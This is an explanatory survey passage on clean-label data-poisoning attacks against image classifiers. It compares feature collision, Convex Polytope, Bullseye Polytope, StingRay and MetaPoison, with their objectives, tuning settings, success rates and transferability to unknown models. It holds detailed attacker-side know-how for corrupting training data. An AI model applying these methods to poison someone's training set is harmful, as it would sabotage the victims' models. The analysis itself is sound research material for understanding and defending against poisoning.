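Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 in steps of 5 and ran 30 trials per setting. Each trial used a random target from the test set, and each poison had its own random base. They repeated the experiment for two pairs of classes, trying to get airplanes classified as frogs and birds classified as dogs, and tested opacities of 30% and 20%.

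The success rate rose steadily with the number of poisons and was lower at the lower opacity. With 50 poisons, about 60% of the attacks on birds succeeded. The standard error for 30 trials at this rate is 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from the low 40s to the high 70s. The upward trend is more reliable than the rate measured at any one number of poisons.

Fifty poisons are still a tiny part of the training data. If the victim adds them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trains in batches of 128, only about one batch in eight contains a poison. Shafahi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier targeted attack whose poisons had to fill at least 12.5% of every batch, or 16 images out of 128.

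Choosing an outlier as the target may also help. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the 50 airplanes that the clean model classified correctly but with the lowest confidence, using 50 poison frogs at 30% opacity for each. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of random airplanes. If the 53% comes from the usual 30 trials, the standard error of the 17-point difference is about 11 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

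Later work by Xu and colleagues supports the idea that some targets are much easier than others, but suggests that the finished model's confidence can be a poor guide to which ones. They measured how often a clean model classifies a picture correctly throughout training, averaged over many training runs. They then tested gradient matching, a different poisoning attack, on networks trained from scratch. Among airplanes that the finished model classified with near certainty, the attack succeeded on 47% of those classified correctly most often during training and 91% of a group classified correctly less often, even though average confidence was slightly higher in the second group. The model was highly confident about all these airplanes, so the result doesn't show that low-confidence targets are a bad choice. To measure how often a target is classified correctly during training, an attacker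 also needs the victim's training data, or something similar, and enough computing power to train the model many times.

### The settings an attacker has to choose

The experiment with frozen layers needed one base and a few crafting settings. The end-to-end attack also requires choosing the opacity, the set of bases and the number of poisons, and most settings can be too high or too low.

| Setting | Values used | Risk at one extreme | Risk at the other extreme |
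|---|---|---|---|
| β, the weight on staying close to the base | 0.25, rescaled by image size (InceptionV3); 0.1 (AlexNet) | Too low: the poison looks odd, and a reviewer may reject it | Too high: the poison never reaches the target's features |
| Rounds of crafting | At most 1,000 (InceptionV3); 12,000 (AlexNet) | Too few: crafting ends before the features collide | Too many: crafting costs more for little gain |
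| Step size λ | No value given | Too small: crafting needs more rounds | Too large: each step overshoots, and the features may never collide |
| Stopping distance in feature space | 3 (InceptionV3) | Too small: the algorithm uses every round without reaching it | Too large: a clean picture may be closer to the target than the poison is |
| Watermark opacity γ | 20% or 30% | Too low: retraining separates the poisons from the target | Too high: people can see the target, as at 50% |
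| Bases | A random picture for each poison | One base: the network becomes robust to altered copies of it | Many bases: the attacker has to find more suitable pictures |
| Number of poisons | 1 to 70 | Too few: retraining moves the poisons and leaves the target behind | Too many: more pictures have to get past collection and review |
| Target | Random pictures, or the 50 least confidently classified airplanes | A typical picture: the attack fails more often | An outlier: it may not be the picture the attacker cares about |

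Shafahi and colleagues report success rates at different values only for opacity, the number of poisons and the choice of target. For the other settings, the risks in the table follow from how the algorithm works, and the experiments don't show how wide the safe range is.

The values also don't carry over from one network to another. The rescaled β for InceptionV3 is about 0.000015 for a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, counting every pixel value as one dimension. The AlexNet's β was 0.1, almost 7,000 times as large. The stopping distance of 3 is also specific to InceptionV3's feature space, so an attacker with a different extractor would have to find a new distance.

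Matching every feature can also make a poison look wrong, even without a watermark. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) note in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that the objective puts hundreds or thousands of constraints on each picture, one for each feature. The algorithm often meets these constraints by drawing visible parts of the target into the poison. When the researchers used feature collision to turn pictures of hooks into poisons for a fish target, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. A larger β would suppress such traces, but the poison's features would then match the target's less closely.

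Crafting the poisons also takes more computation. At 12,000 rounds for each of 50 poisons, an attack on one target takes 600,000 forward and backward passes, compared with at most 1,000 for the single InceptionV3 poison. The AlexNet is much smaller, so each pass takes less computation. 12,000 rounds may also be more than necessary, since Schwarzschild and colleagues later reached a 92% success rate in a similar setting with at most 1,200.

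More poisons can't always make up for a difficult target. In another of their gradient-matching tests, Xu and colleagues raised the poison budget from 1% to 5% of the training set for ten targets that the clean model classified very consistently. The success rate rose only from 64% to 73%, while attacks on ten inconsistently classified targets succeeded every time with a 1% budget. An attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified therefore can't rely on a larger budget, although feature collision may respond differently.

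### What favoured the attack

The attacker had the exact weights the victim started from, so every poison collided with the target in feature space when retraining began. Poisons crafted on a surrogate model might start far from the target in the victim's feature space.

The small network probably helped the attack too. If the attack works because the network can't separate the target from 50 varied poisons, a network with more capacity might learn to separate them. The AlexNet also misclassified about a quarter of clean test pictures, so many targets were presumably near a decision boundary before the attack. If the random targets included pictures that the clean model misclassified, a few may have already had the attacker's chosen label. That would be about 3% of the targets if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

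The low learning rate kept the network close to the one the attacker had studied. Ten passes in batches of 128 come to about 3,900 steps, and the optimiser, Adam, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each step. At a rate of 0.0000185, few weights could have moved by more than about 0.07 in total. The loss had levelled off by the last few passes, so the network had finished adjusting to the poisons. A higher rate would probably change the features more, and the poisons' collision with the target might not last long enough to make the network misclassify it.

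The choice of data may have mattered most. The victim fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the same ten-class dataset used for pretraining. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this amounts to letting an attacker alter the training set for only the last few passes. It also gives the poisons an unusually strong influence from the first step, because the network already fits all the clean training pictures. When a developer adapts a model to a new task, the final layer doesn't yet know the new classes, so the clean pictures also produce large gradients. These change the features the poisons rely on and can weaken their effect on the target.

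## What happens when the attacker does not know the victim's model?

An attacker who doesn't know which pretrained network the victim will use has to craft the poisons on surrogate models. Zhu and colleagues tested feature collision with poisons crafted on 18 surrogates at once, but it succeeded on at most half of the targets for each victim network. They developed another attack, Convex Polytope, that surrounds the target with poisons in feature space instead of moving every poison onto it.

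### Why collisions fail on other networks

Two networks can label almost every picture the same way and still compute very different features, because they start training from different random weights and may differ in architecture and number of features. The collision algorithm adjusts a dog picture until one network computes the features of a fish for it, but the same adjustments may change another network's features only slightly or not at all.

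In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) estimate how much of an attack's effect carries over. Suppose the attacker changes an input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. The victim's loss then rises by about

ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where g is the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and θ is the angle between the two networks' gradients. An attacker who has the victim's own network works at θ = 0. At 60 degrees the change has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. Demontis and colleagues derive this for evasion and for poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, but the same reasoning helps to explain why collisions fade. A step that brings the poison closer to the target in the surrogate's feature space brings it less close, or no closer, in the feature space of a victim whose gradients point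 elsewhere.

An obvious remedy is to collide on several networks at once. In their test of feature collision, Zhu and colleagues minimised

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖fᵢ(pⱼ) − fᵢ(t)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²,

where fᵢ is the feature extractor of surrogate i and pⱼ is poison number j. Dividing by the squared length of the target's features keeps networks with large feature values from dominating the sum.

This is a hard problem because every surrogate adds one condition for each of its features. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If each of 18 surrogates had 500 features, every poison would have to meet 9,000 conditions by changing 3,072 values, each only within the perturbation bound. The algorithm can only find a compromise between these conditions. Even a perfect collision on all 18 surrogates wouldn't guarantee a collision on a network outside the ensemble.

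### A weighted average instead of a collision

Convex Polytope asks less of each poison. The attacker looks for k poisons and a set of weights aᵢⱼ that minimise

½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖².

Each poison must stay within the perturbation bound. For each surrogate, the weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, so the target's features should be a weighted average of the poisons' features. The possible weighted averages form a convex polytope, which is a line segment for two poisons and a triangle for three.

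In the example above, five poisons together would now have to meet 9,000 conditions using 15,360 pixel values, whereas five collisions would have to meet 45,000. Each surrogate also has its own weights, so the target's position among the poisons can differ between networks. The finished pictures show far fewer traces of the target because no single poison has to match its features.

The reason this changes the target's label follows from the score used earlier for a frozen extractor, s(x) = w·f(x) + c, which is positive for "dog" and negative for "fish". If f(t) is the weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights a₁ to aₖ, then

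s(t) = a₁s(p₁) + a₂s(p₂) + … + aₖs(pₖ).

Because the weights add up to 1, taking the weighted average leaves the constant c unchanged. A classifier that fits all the poisons gives each of them a positive score, and a weighted average of positive numbers is positive, so the target's score is positive and the classifier must label it "dog". With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the dog score and the score of each other class.

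Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target is outside the polytope, at least one linear classifier fits every poison and still labels the target correctly. Its boundary lies halfway between the target and the nearest point of the polytope, at right angles to the line joining them, so all the poisons are on the other side from the target. Training on the rest of the data may not find this classifier, however.

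The target will almost never be exactly inside the polytope on the victim's network, because five poisons enclose a region of at most four dimensions and feature spaces have hundreds. The attack's success therefore depends on the distance r between the target and the nearest weighted average of the poisons. By the same algebra as for a single poison, the attack is certain to succeed if the average of the poisons' distances from the boundary, taken with the same weights, exceeds r. With Convex Polytope, the target can be close to any point between the poisons, whereas feature collision requires it to be close to one of them.

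An example with one feature shows the benefit of placing poisons on both sides of the target instead of on top of it. Suppose the target is at 0 and, on the victim's network, each poison lands up to 2 units away from its position on the surrogate. Two colliding poisons, both at 0 on the surrogate, may land at 1 and 2. A boundary at 0.5 then classifies both poisons as labeled and leaves the target in its own class. Poisons placed at −3 and 3 can land no closer to the target than −1 and 1, so the target stays between them.

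### Ensembles, dropout and several layers

In each round, the crafting algorithm first searches for the best weights for each surrogate while keeping the pictures fixed. It then keeps the weights fixed, takes one gradient step on the pixels and resets any pixel that has moved beyond the bound. Zhu and colleagues ran at most 4,000 rounds.

Zhu and colleagues trained six architectures three times each, with a different dropout rate each time, to produce 18 surrogates. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each training step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but the team left it on while crafting the poisons, at rates of 20%, 25% and 30%. Each round of crafting therefore used slightly different versions of the surrogates, and the poisons had to work on all of them. This gives the attacker much of the variety of a larger ensemble without the memory needed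 to hold more networks.

Simpler surrogates can produce attacks that transfer better. When Demontis and colleagues used evasion attacks to make classifiers confuse handwritten eights and nines, attacks crafted on models kept simple by strong regularisation transferred better on average than those crafted on more flexible ones. A flexible model's loss changes more when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data, so an attack may exploit a quirk that the victim's model lacks. Dropout during crafting may similarly help by making the attack less dependent on the quirks of any one network.

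Zhu and colleagues pretrained their networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned each victim on 500 others, 50 from each class. The attacker poisoned five of the ship images in this set (1% of it) so that the victim would label one particular frog image as a ship. The researchers repeated this for 50 frog images. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255.

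The Convex Polytope attack was tested on eight victim networks. Six had the same architectures as the attacker's surrogate models but different random starting weights, which makes the attack grey-box. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures absent from the surrogates, which makes it black-box. With frozen feature extractors, the attack's success rate was above or close to 50% for most victims. Each victim's rate is based on 50 targets and has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small differences between networks may be due to chance. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) reports that Convex Polytope's success rate was on average 20 percentage points higher than feature collision's.

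The black-box attacker still had access to the victim's pretraining data and used surrogates pretrained on the same 48,000 images. That is plausible when the victim downloads a network trained on a public dataset such as ImageNet, but not when a company pretrains on private pictures. When Aghakhani and colleagues gave surrogates and victims separate pretraining images, the success rate of Convex Polytope was only 20–25%. Part of the drop may be because the pretraining sets were half as large as before.

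End-to-end fine-tuning was even harder to attack. When the attacker applied Convex Polytope only to the last layer's features, almost every attack failed. No attack succeeded on ResNet50, even though that architecture was among the surrogates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a deep network can learn to distinguish the poisons from the target because the poisons all come from one class.

To solve this, they cut each surrogate into blocks and required a weighted average after every block. A classifier using only an early block's features would separate the classes less well, so the target should be easier to pull away from its own class there. The shallow pieces also serve as extra surrogates. With 12 surrogates from four architectures, this version succeeded on more than 60% of targets for every grey-box victim. It failed against GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs most from those of the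 surrogates.

Convex Polytope achieved a success rate similar to that of Shafahi and colleagues with far fewer than their 50 poison images, but its poisons made up ten times as large a share of the training images.

### Moving the target to the centre

Convex Polytope's loss reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope. The algorithm then has no reason to move it further in, so the target tends to end up near the edge, where a small change in the features can leave it outside. The Bullseye Polytope attack of Aghakhani and colleagues fixes every weight at 1/k and minimises

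½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖².

This loss is zero only when the target is at the average position of the poisons.

In the example with one feature, suppose the poisons are at −0.5 and 5.5 on the surrogate. The target at 0 is between them, and weights of 11/12 and 1/12 bring Convex Polytope's loss to zero. But if the nearer poison is one unit higher on the victim's network, at 0.5, both poisons are on the same side of the target. Bullseye Polytope would keep adjusting the pictures because the poisons' average position on the surrogate is 2.5, not 0. It would stop at positions such as −3 and 3, where the target would still be between the poisons if one of them shifted by one unit.

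Bullseye Polytope penalises only the distance between the poisons' average and the target, so it differs from feature collision even with equal weights. Feature collision penalises each poison for its own distance from the target, so it would try to move the poisons at −3 and 3 towards 0. Aghakhani and colleagues correct Zhu and colleagues' description of feature collision as the special case with equal weights.

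Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights to check that the benefit comes from centring the target and not merely from fixing the weights. Success generally rose as the weights became more even, especially on black-box victims. The weights produced by Convex Polytope were as uneven as if only about three of the five poisons had shared the weight equally. Aghakhani and colleagues also argue from theory that the order of the training examples shouldn't matter and that, by a known theorem, any function of a set that ignores order depends only on an average of some features of its members. They acknowledge that these need not be the features the attacker averages, so the experiment is the better evidence.

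Fixing the weights also makes crafting poisons much faster. Crafting five poisons with Convex Polytope took about 17 hours on a graphics processor, including about 15 hours of searching for weights.

| Test | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Success with frozen extractors, 5 poisons, 800 rounds | 37.25% | 42.5% |
| Success with frozen extractors, 10 poisons, 800 rounds | 51.25% | 57.75% |
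| Crafting time, 5 poisons, 4,000 rounds | 1,002 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Crafting time, 10 poisons, 800 rounds | 603 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Success with frozen extractors and no shared pretraining images | 20–25% | 20–25% |

The success rates with frozen extractors are averages over six grey-box and two black-box victims, but they are based on only 50 targets, so the gaps of 5 or 6 points are weak evidence by themselves. The difference in speed is clear. The gap in success was much larger for end-to-end victims. After 1,500 rounds, Bullseye Polytope led Convex Polytope by an average of 18 points, and by 27 when the attacker averaged each poison's features over three random draws of dropout in every round. That version took 98 minutes, compared with 1,180 for Convex Polytope. On three of the black-box victims, the two versions of Bullseye Polytope led by about 18 and 24 points, but neither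 attack worked on GoogLeNet.

With frozen extractors, Bullseye Polytope's success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten and 75% with 25, or 5% of the fine-tuning set. Larger perturbations also helped at first. The success rate was 4.5% at a bound of about 3 on the scale from 0 to 255, 33% at about 8 and roughly 40% at about 13, but raising the bound as far as 76 made little further difference. Aghakhani and colleagues found that their usual bound of 25 left noticeable noise. An attacker who wants clean-looking pictures can use a bound of 8 instead, which lowers the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

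They traced most failures to clean pictures of frogs, the target's class, that were close to the target in the victim's feature space. The victim often classified some of the poisons as frogs too. With five poisons, it gave only 84% of them their own label, so the guarantee, which assumes a classifier that fits every poison, often didn't apply. Extra poisons barely reduced the crafting loss, but they made it more likely that poisons near the target would outnumber the clean frogs there.

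A target without such neighbours should be easier to capture. Guo and Liu, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, report 100% success on CIFAR-10 against a network whose architecture and weights the attacker doesn't know. But their main target was a picture of a plain black card, which belongs to none of the ten classes, so no clean training pictures counteract the poisons. A single poison succeeded in only 10.4% of attempts, and the model's confidence in the attacker's label reached 100% with six poisons. Guo and Liu didn't compare their attack with Convex Polytope. Like Demontis and colleagues, they found that a better surrogate can produce less effective poisons. Poisons crafted on a network with 92% accuracy had almost no effect on a victim with 74% accuracy, but the reverse worked well.

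Bullseye Polytope can also target an object rather than a single photograph if the attacker replaces the target's features with the average features of several pictures of the object. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on 14 cars photographed from all sides, with the same budget of five poisons. When the victim froze the feature extractor, using five target pictures instead of one raised the success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 points, to about 50%. When the victim fine-tuned end to end, a single target picture gave a success rate of 51% on unseen angles, against 34% for Convex Polytope. An attacker may therefore not need the exact test image, at least when the object and its surroundings vary little.

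### What a single surrogate can do

All these results rely on large ensembles. For comparison, Aghakhani and colleagues tested poisons that Schwarzschild and colleagues had crafted on a single ResNet18. The victims were other networks with frozen feature extractors. The poisons made up 25 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images, again 1%, and the perturbation bound was 8.

| Victim's extractor | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope |
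|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own ResNet18 (white-box) | 22% | 33% | 85% |
| A ResNet18 with other weights (grey-box) | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Four other architectures (black-box) | 4–7% | 4–8% | 6–9% |

Changing only the weights lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate by 75 percentage points, and changing the architecture as well lowered it hardly any further. Knowing the architecture therefore helps an attacker with one surrogate very little. The tight bound can't explain the drop, since Bullseye Polytope still reached 33% at about the same bound with the ensemble. The two experiments also used different pretraining data, but the comparison suggests that most of the transfer comes from the variety of the surrogates.

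### Which missing knowledge costs most

"Not knowing the model" can mean several things. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, separate four limits on an attacker, whose initials form the name of their FAIL model:

- Features: which of the model's inputs the attacker can see.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the architecture and training method.
- Instances: how much of the victim's training data the attacker has.
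- Leverage: which inputs the attacker can change.

Suciu and colleagues used the model to test their own attack, StingRay, which makes poisons resemble the target in a middle layer of the network. The attacker starts from pictures that already have the desired label and are close to the target in that layer, then changes the pixels that reduce the distance most. On CIFAR-10, they used the third hidden layer. They expected poisons made with an earlier layer to transfer better but require larger changes to the picture, and the opposite for a later layer. The average poison had fewer than 110 changed pixels.

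StingRay also assumes far more control over training than the polytope attacks do. The victim updates an already trained network in batches of 32 images, and the attacker supplies 4, 16 or all 32 images in a batch (12.5%, 50% or 100%). An attacker who can only post images on the web couldn't control the batches this way. The attack adds poisons until it succeeds on the surrogate or reaches 64 poisons, which is two full batches.

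Suciu and colleagues attacked 100 targets. For each one, the desired label was the class that the attacker's surrogate model rated second most likely, which is easier to produce than a fixed label. The table's middle column gives the success rate on the surrogate. The last column gives the rate on the victim's model when the attacker uses only the poisons that worked on the surrogate.

| Limit on the attacker | On the surrogate | On the victim |
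|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 78% | 70% |
| Features: sees the central 39% of the picture | 87% | 63% |
| Features: sees the central 66% | 84% | 71% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has one layer fewer | 83% | 65% |
| Algorithm: surrogate has half as many neurons in its fully connected layers | 75% | 67% |
| Instances: has 35,000 of the 50,000 training images | 73% | 68% |
| Instances: has 45,000 images, some not the victim's | 82% | 69% |
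| Instances: has 50,000 images, some not the victim's | 70% | 62% |
| Leverage: can change 25% of the picture | 80% | 70% |
| Leverage: can change 50% | 80% | 71% |
| Leverage: can change 75% | 83% | 78% |

Suciu and colleagues label 39% and 66% as the shares of features unknown to the attacker, but these figures match the shares of a 32-by-32-pixel picture left visible after cropping 6 and 3 pixels, respectively, from each edge. The attack also succeeded more often at 66%, as expected if the attacker saw more of the picture.

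The lowest success rates were for an attacker with partly different training images (62%) and one who sees only the centre of the picture (63%). Neither is clearly worse than the white-box rate of 70%, because with 100 targets each rate has a standard error of almost 5 points. In the white-box test, the surrogate and the victim should have behaved identically, but randomness in the training software lowered success from 78% to 70%. No limit in the table made a larger difference than that. For the same reasons, the surprising 78% for an attacker who can change only three quarters of the picture is not clearly better than the white-box rate.

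The changes to the algorithm were also small. Removing one layer or half the neurons from part of a small network leaves it much closer to the original than GoogLeNet is to ResNet50, so the table doesn't show that StingRay would still work if the victim used a substantially different architecture.

Limited knowledge reduced the attacker's success much more in malware detection. Suciu and colleagues made 1,717 attacks on a linear classifier that detects malicious Android apps from 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. The white-box success rate was 50%. It fell to 33–35% when the attacker didn't know the learning method or its settings, and to 27% when the attacker had only a tenth of the training data. An attacker who could change only features from the app's manifest file, about 40% of the total,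 succeeded in 32% of attempts. But an attacker who knew only 60% of the features succeeded in 12%, and one who knew only 20% succeeded in 3%.

Missing features therefore reduced the attack's success most for malware but made little difference for pictures. Cropping a photograph removes its edges, which usually contain little information about the object in it, whereas a malware detector may rely heavily on features that the attacker has never seen.

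### Settings the attacker cannot check

Ignorance of the victim's model also changes what the attacker has to tune.

| Attack | Settings to choose | Settings of feature collision that it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Convex Polytope | Surrogates, dropout rates, perturbation bound, number of poisons, rounds, step size; layers for end-to-end victims | β, stopping distance, watermark opacity |
| Bullseye Polytope | The same, plus the number of dropout draws per round if the attacker averages them | The same |
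| StingRay | Layer for the collision, perturbation limit, allowed distance between base and target, share of each batch, maximum number of poisons | β, watermark opacity |

The polytope attacks have about as many settings as feature collision, but theirs should carry over more easily between models. The perturbation bound is measured in pixel values, so it means the same thing for every network, unlike β and the stopping distance. Dividing by the length of the target's features also removes most differences in scale between surrogates. Bullseye Polytope's success rate is flat above a bound of about 13, which suggests that a wide range of bounds would work. Choosing the surrogates takes the most work because the attacker has to train a dozen or more networks, and the failures on GoogLeNet indicate that even a varied ensemble can produce poisons that fail on the victim's network.

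An attacker without access to the victim's model can test these choices only on surrogate models, and the results can be badly misleading. In the StingRay experiments, an attacker who saw only the centre of each picture would have expected 87% of the attacks to work, but only 63% did. An attacker who knew a fifth of the malware features would have expected 79% to work, but only 3% did.

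## Does optimising for the trained result beat feature collision?

Feature collision matches the poisons' features to the target's in the current network and ignores how training on the poisons will change that network. MetaPoison, an attack by Huang and colleagues, instead chooses poisons by estimating how a model would label the target after training on them. It beat feature collision when the victim fine-tuned all the layers. It also worked on networks trained from scratch, where a simpler method, gradient matching, later reached higher success rates with far less computation.

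### One optimisation inside another

The attacker wants the poisons that solve

X_p* = argmin L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ*(X_p)).

Here x_t is the target, y_adv is the label the attacker wants it to get, and the adversarial loss L_adv is low when the model gives the target that label. The weights θ*(X_p) are the ones the victim obtains by training on the clean images X_c and the poisons X_p together:

θ*(X_p) = argmin_θ L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; θ).

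Y holds the correct labels, and no pixel of a poison may change by more than the perturbation bound. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's minimisation contains the victim's. To judge a candidate poison exactly, the attacker would have to train a classifier on it and see how that classifier labels the fish.

To improve the poisons, the attacker needs the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to their pixels, which affect this loss only through the trained weights. If the training loss has a single minimum, the attacker can use calculus to compute the gradient directly. Apart from a factor of 1/n, the result is Koh and Liang's influence formula, with the loss on the target computed for the attacker's label. For logistic regression, *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) uses global optimisation to search for the best possible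 attack.

Deep networks have many minima, and the one that training finds depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. An attacker could treat the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiate through every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, point out that doing this directly would take terabytes of storage even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits, because the computer has to keep the result of every operation. The attacker would also need a new gradient after each change to the poisons. Before MetaPoison, researchers tried differentiating through 60 to 200 training steps of a deep network, and the attack failed.

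### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison replaces the full training run with two steps. Starting from weights θ₀, the attacker computes

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇θ L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇θ L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; θ₁)

and then changes the poisons in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss at θ₂:

X_p ← X_p − β∇_{X_p} L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ₂).

The numbers α and β are the step sizes for the weights and the pixels. (This β has nothing to do with the β of feature collision.)

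Approximating full training with two gradient steps can underestimate the size of a poison's effect but still get its direction right. Consider a model with one weight, θ, and a poison with one pixel, x. Let the training loss be ½(θ − x)², so that full training would end at θ = x, and let the adversarial loss be ½(θ − 3)². With x = 1, θ₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, the two steps give θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.19. Raising x by a small amount raises θ₂ by 0.19 times that amount, whereas full training would raise θ by the whole amount. The gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to x is therefore (0.19 − 3) × 0.19 ≈ −0.53 with two steps and (1 − 3) × 1 = −2 with full training. Both gradients are negative, so the attacker lowers the adversarial loss by raising x in either case.

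Huang and colleagues give several reasons for stopping so early. Under mild conditions, the approximation error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while rounding errors grow. A long look-ahead also fits the poisons to one training run, which the victim won't repeat. In their tests, a single step gave worse poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better.

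Even with a short look-ahead, poisons crafted on one surrogate fitted that network at that moment of its training and failed to steer a newly initialised one. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages. At the start, the first is untrained, the second has trained for one epoch (one pass through the training data), and so on up to 23. The attacker then repeats the following round 60 times:

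1. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps on data that include the poisons. Repeat this on fresh batches until the whole training set has been used.
2. Average the adversarial losses of the copies.
3. Change the poisons' pixels to lower this average, and reset any pixel that exceeds the bound.
4. Train each original surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. Restart any surrogate from new random weights once it has reached the last epoch.

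Using surrogates at different stages of training prevents the poisons from working only early or only late in training, and restarting the surrogates prevents the poisons from fitting 24 particular sets of starting weights. The ensemble is essential, since poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective. Success levelled off at around 24 surrogates. The evidence for restarting is weaker, with success rates of 60% with restarts and 51% without over about 100 victims. If each rate comes from 100 victims, the difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

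The average adversarial loss fell from about 9 to 4 in the first 25 rounds and then levelled off. A negative value would mean that the copies gave the target the attacker's label, so two steps were never enough to flip the target. The small effects add up over a victim's full training run. Huang and colleagues also found that poisons kept getting more effective for up to 200 rounds, long after the loss had levelled off. An attacker therefore can't use the loss to decide when to stop and has to train test victims instead.

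### The comparison under end-to-end fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues as closely as they could, with the same two pairs of classes and 30 random targets for each pair. MetaPoison normally changes pixels by up to 8 and slightly shifts the picture's colours, but they switched off the colour shift here because feature collision doesn't have one.

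MetaPoison succeeded in all 30 attempts with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images (0.05%). Feature collision succeeded on about 60% of the bird targets with 50 poisons. MetaPoison also worked without the watermark that feature collision needed. With only 30 attempts, MetaPoison's true failure rate could be as high as about 10%, but even then it would succeed far more often than feature collision.

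The attacker knew the victim's starting weights, because Huang and colleagues pretrained one network for 100 epochs and used its weights both to craft the poisons and to start every victim. Feature collision had the same advantage in the original experiment, so this knowledge doesn't favour either method. However, the 100% result doesn't apply to a victim who starts from different pretrained weights.

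The 25 poisons also came from a set of 5,000 that Huang and colleagues had crafted together. In a separate test on networks trained from scratch, 500 poisons taken from such a set worked better than 500 crafted on their own. This helps an attacker who posts thousands of images and can't control which ones a victim collects, but it means crafting 5,000 poisons to use 25.

W. Ronny Huang and Tom Goldstein co-wrote both the feature-collision paper and the MetaPoison paper, so the comparison isn't independent. They knew the older attack well and had no obvious reason to run it badly, but MetaPoison's evidence that feature collision needs the watermark is still weaker than a result from another group would be.

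The poisons also behave differently in feature space. In one successful attack, the five poisons started out neither near the target nor among other images of the target's class, but fine-tuning still moved the target across the boundary. Huang and colleagues have no simple explanation for what the poisons do instead of colliding, and compare them to adversarial examples, whose patterns people usually can't interpret.

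Feature collision left little room for improvement when the feature extractor was frozen. On the dog-and-fish task, one poison made with MetaPoison was also enough for each of ten targets, but the network was different and only 82% accurate on clean pictures.

MetaPoison lets the attacker choose any adversarial loss, so it allows attacks that feature collision doesn't. Feature collision can only give the target the label of the poisons. Huang and colleagues altered photographs of birds so that models would fail to recognise a particular bird, as somebody might alter their own photographs to avoid being identified later. With 10% of the training set poisoned, models mislabelled 100% of the target birds and 95% of the target airplanes. When the same number of poisons was spread over all ten classes, models gave the target the attacker's chosen label 40–50% of the time. Attempts to lower a model's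 accuracy on all images raised its error rate by only a few percentage points.

### Victims that train from scratch

To test training from scratch, Huang and colleagues attacked ten targets for each pair of classes and trained six victim models on each set of poisons for 200 epochs. With 500 poisons (1% of the training set), MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of cases, depending on the architecture and the classes. When the goal was to make a ResNet20 label birds as dogs, it succeeded in 72% of cases. Feature collision never succeeded in attacks on birds at any poison budget tested.

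MetaPoison's success rate fell most between poison budgets of 1% and 0.1%. Some attacks still worked with five poisoned images, and occasionally one altered dog image was enough to poison a ResNet20. These rates are less certain than they would be with 60 independent trials per class pair, because the 60 victim models share ten targets and some targets are much easier than others.

The features of 50 poisons in one successful attack suggest what happens during training. At first the network hardly separates the target's class from the poisons' class. As it learns to separate them, the target gradually moves towards the poisons' class and doesn't move back. In the trained network, the early layers still place the poisons among images of the target's class, and only the last layer places them with their own. The poisons seem to share enough with the target at every level that the network can't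 separate the two, although the attacker didn't optimise for matching features.

The attack still works when the victim's training procedure differs from the attacker's. Success fell somewhat when the victim changed the learning rate or batch size, or used data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images). Poisons also transferred between architectures. Those crafted on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on the other two networks tested, but those crafted on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, a rescaling step that VGG13 lacks, may have made the ResNet20 poisons more general. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can choose the surrogate whose poisons transfer best.

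They also tested the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains an image classifier on uploaded data without revealing its architecture or training method. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons crafted on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. The rate is imprecise with so few models, but the result shows that the poisons can work on a commercial system the attacker knows very little about.

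### Matching gradients instead of simulating training

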